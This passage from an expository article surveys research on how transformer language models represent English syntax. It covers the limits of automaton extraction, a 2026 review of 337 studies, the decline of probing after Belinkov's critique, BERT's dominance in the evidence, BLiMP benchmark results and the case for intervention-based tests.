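This is good agreement for such a large vocabulary, and the extraction took minutes. But the automaton lacks most of what makes automata useful for studying grammar. Its states are clusters of outputs, so a state records only something like the text so far probably being about sport. It can't distinguish a singular subject from a plural one unless the difference affects the topic. The 40 states also come with more than 32 million transition weights, too many to read as a set of rules. The automaton is a workable imitation of a text classifier, but the 84% doesn't measure knowledge of syntax.

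### English has no answer key

No complete description of English exists to compare an extracted grammar with, even if the extraction is perfect. Researchers can check a model against linguists' parse trees or against sentences that speakers have accepted or rejected, but both cover only part of the language.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on what transformers have learned about syntax. It sorts the studies much as Millière does, into behavioural, probing and mechanistic ones. Mechanistic studies examine or change a model's internal components. The three groups are fairly balanced over the whole period. The review has no category for automaton extraction, and it leaves out studies that focus on recurrent networks, where most of the extraction work was done.

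Probing studies of BERT and similar models fell from 24 in 2022 to nine in 2023, a drop that Graichen and colleagues connect with an influential critique of the method by Yonatan Belinkov. The decline is partly due to classification, because they count studies that combine probes with interventions as mechanistic rather than as probing. More precisely, researchers now seldom rely on probes alone. That is a reasonable response to the problems with probes, but it leaves a gap in the evidence. There are almost no pure probing studies of models like GPT, which predict the next word, and Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that findings from BERT-like models may not carry over to them.

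The evidence is also narrow. BERT accounts for 30% of the model results, or 58% with its variants, so much of what the field has established about syntax concerns a small model from 2018, of a type that few people now use to generate text. English is the only language in 69% of the articles and appears in 91%.

Graichen and colleagues wanted to summarise the findings of all these studies, but the definitions and methods varied too much, so they used results from BLiMP instead. BLiMP is a behavioural benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Brett knew what many waiters find" and "Brett knew that many waiters find". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The average score was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The median was above 85% for each of the three kinds of agreement, but below 75% for several phenomena that involve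 meaning as well as form, such as which noun a pronoun can refer to. The best model matched or exceeded human performance in seven of the 11 categories with results.

A model can prefer the right sentence in such a pair because it follows the rule, or because the right sentence contains a more common sequence of words. For this reason, Graichen and colleagues recommend combining behavioural tests with interventions. Researchers can test a single rule this way without a full grammar of English. If a model uses the subject's grammatical number to choose the verb form, then changing how the model represents that number internally should change the verb form, even when the subject is rare or several other nouns come between it and the verb. Agreement suits this test well because the answer is one of two verb forms. The phenomena on which models did worst are harder to turn into such a clear prediction,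 and the review found that they are also among the least studied.
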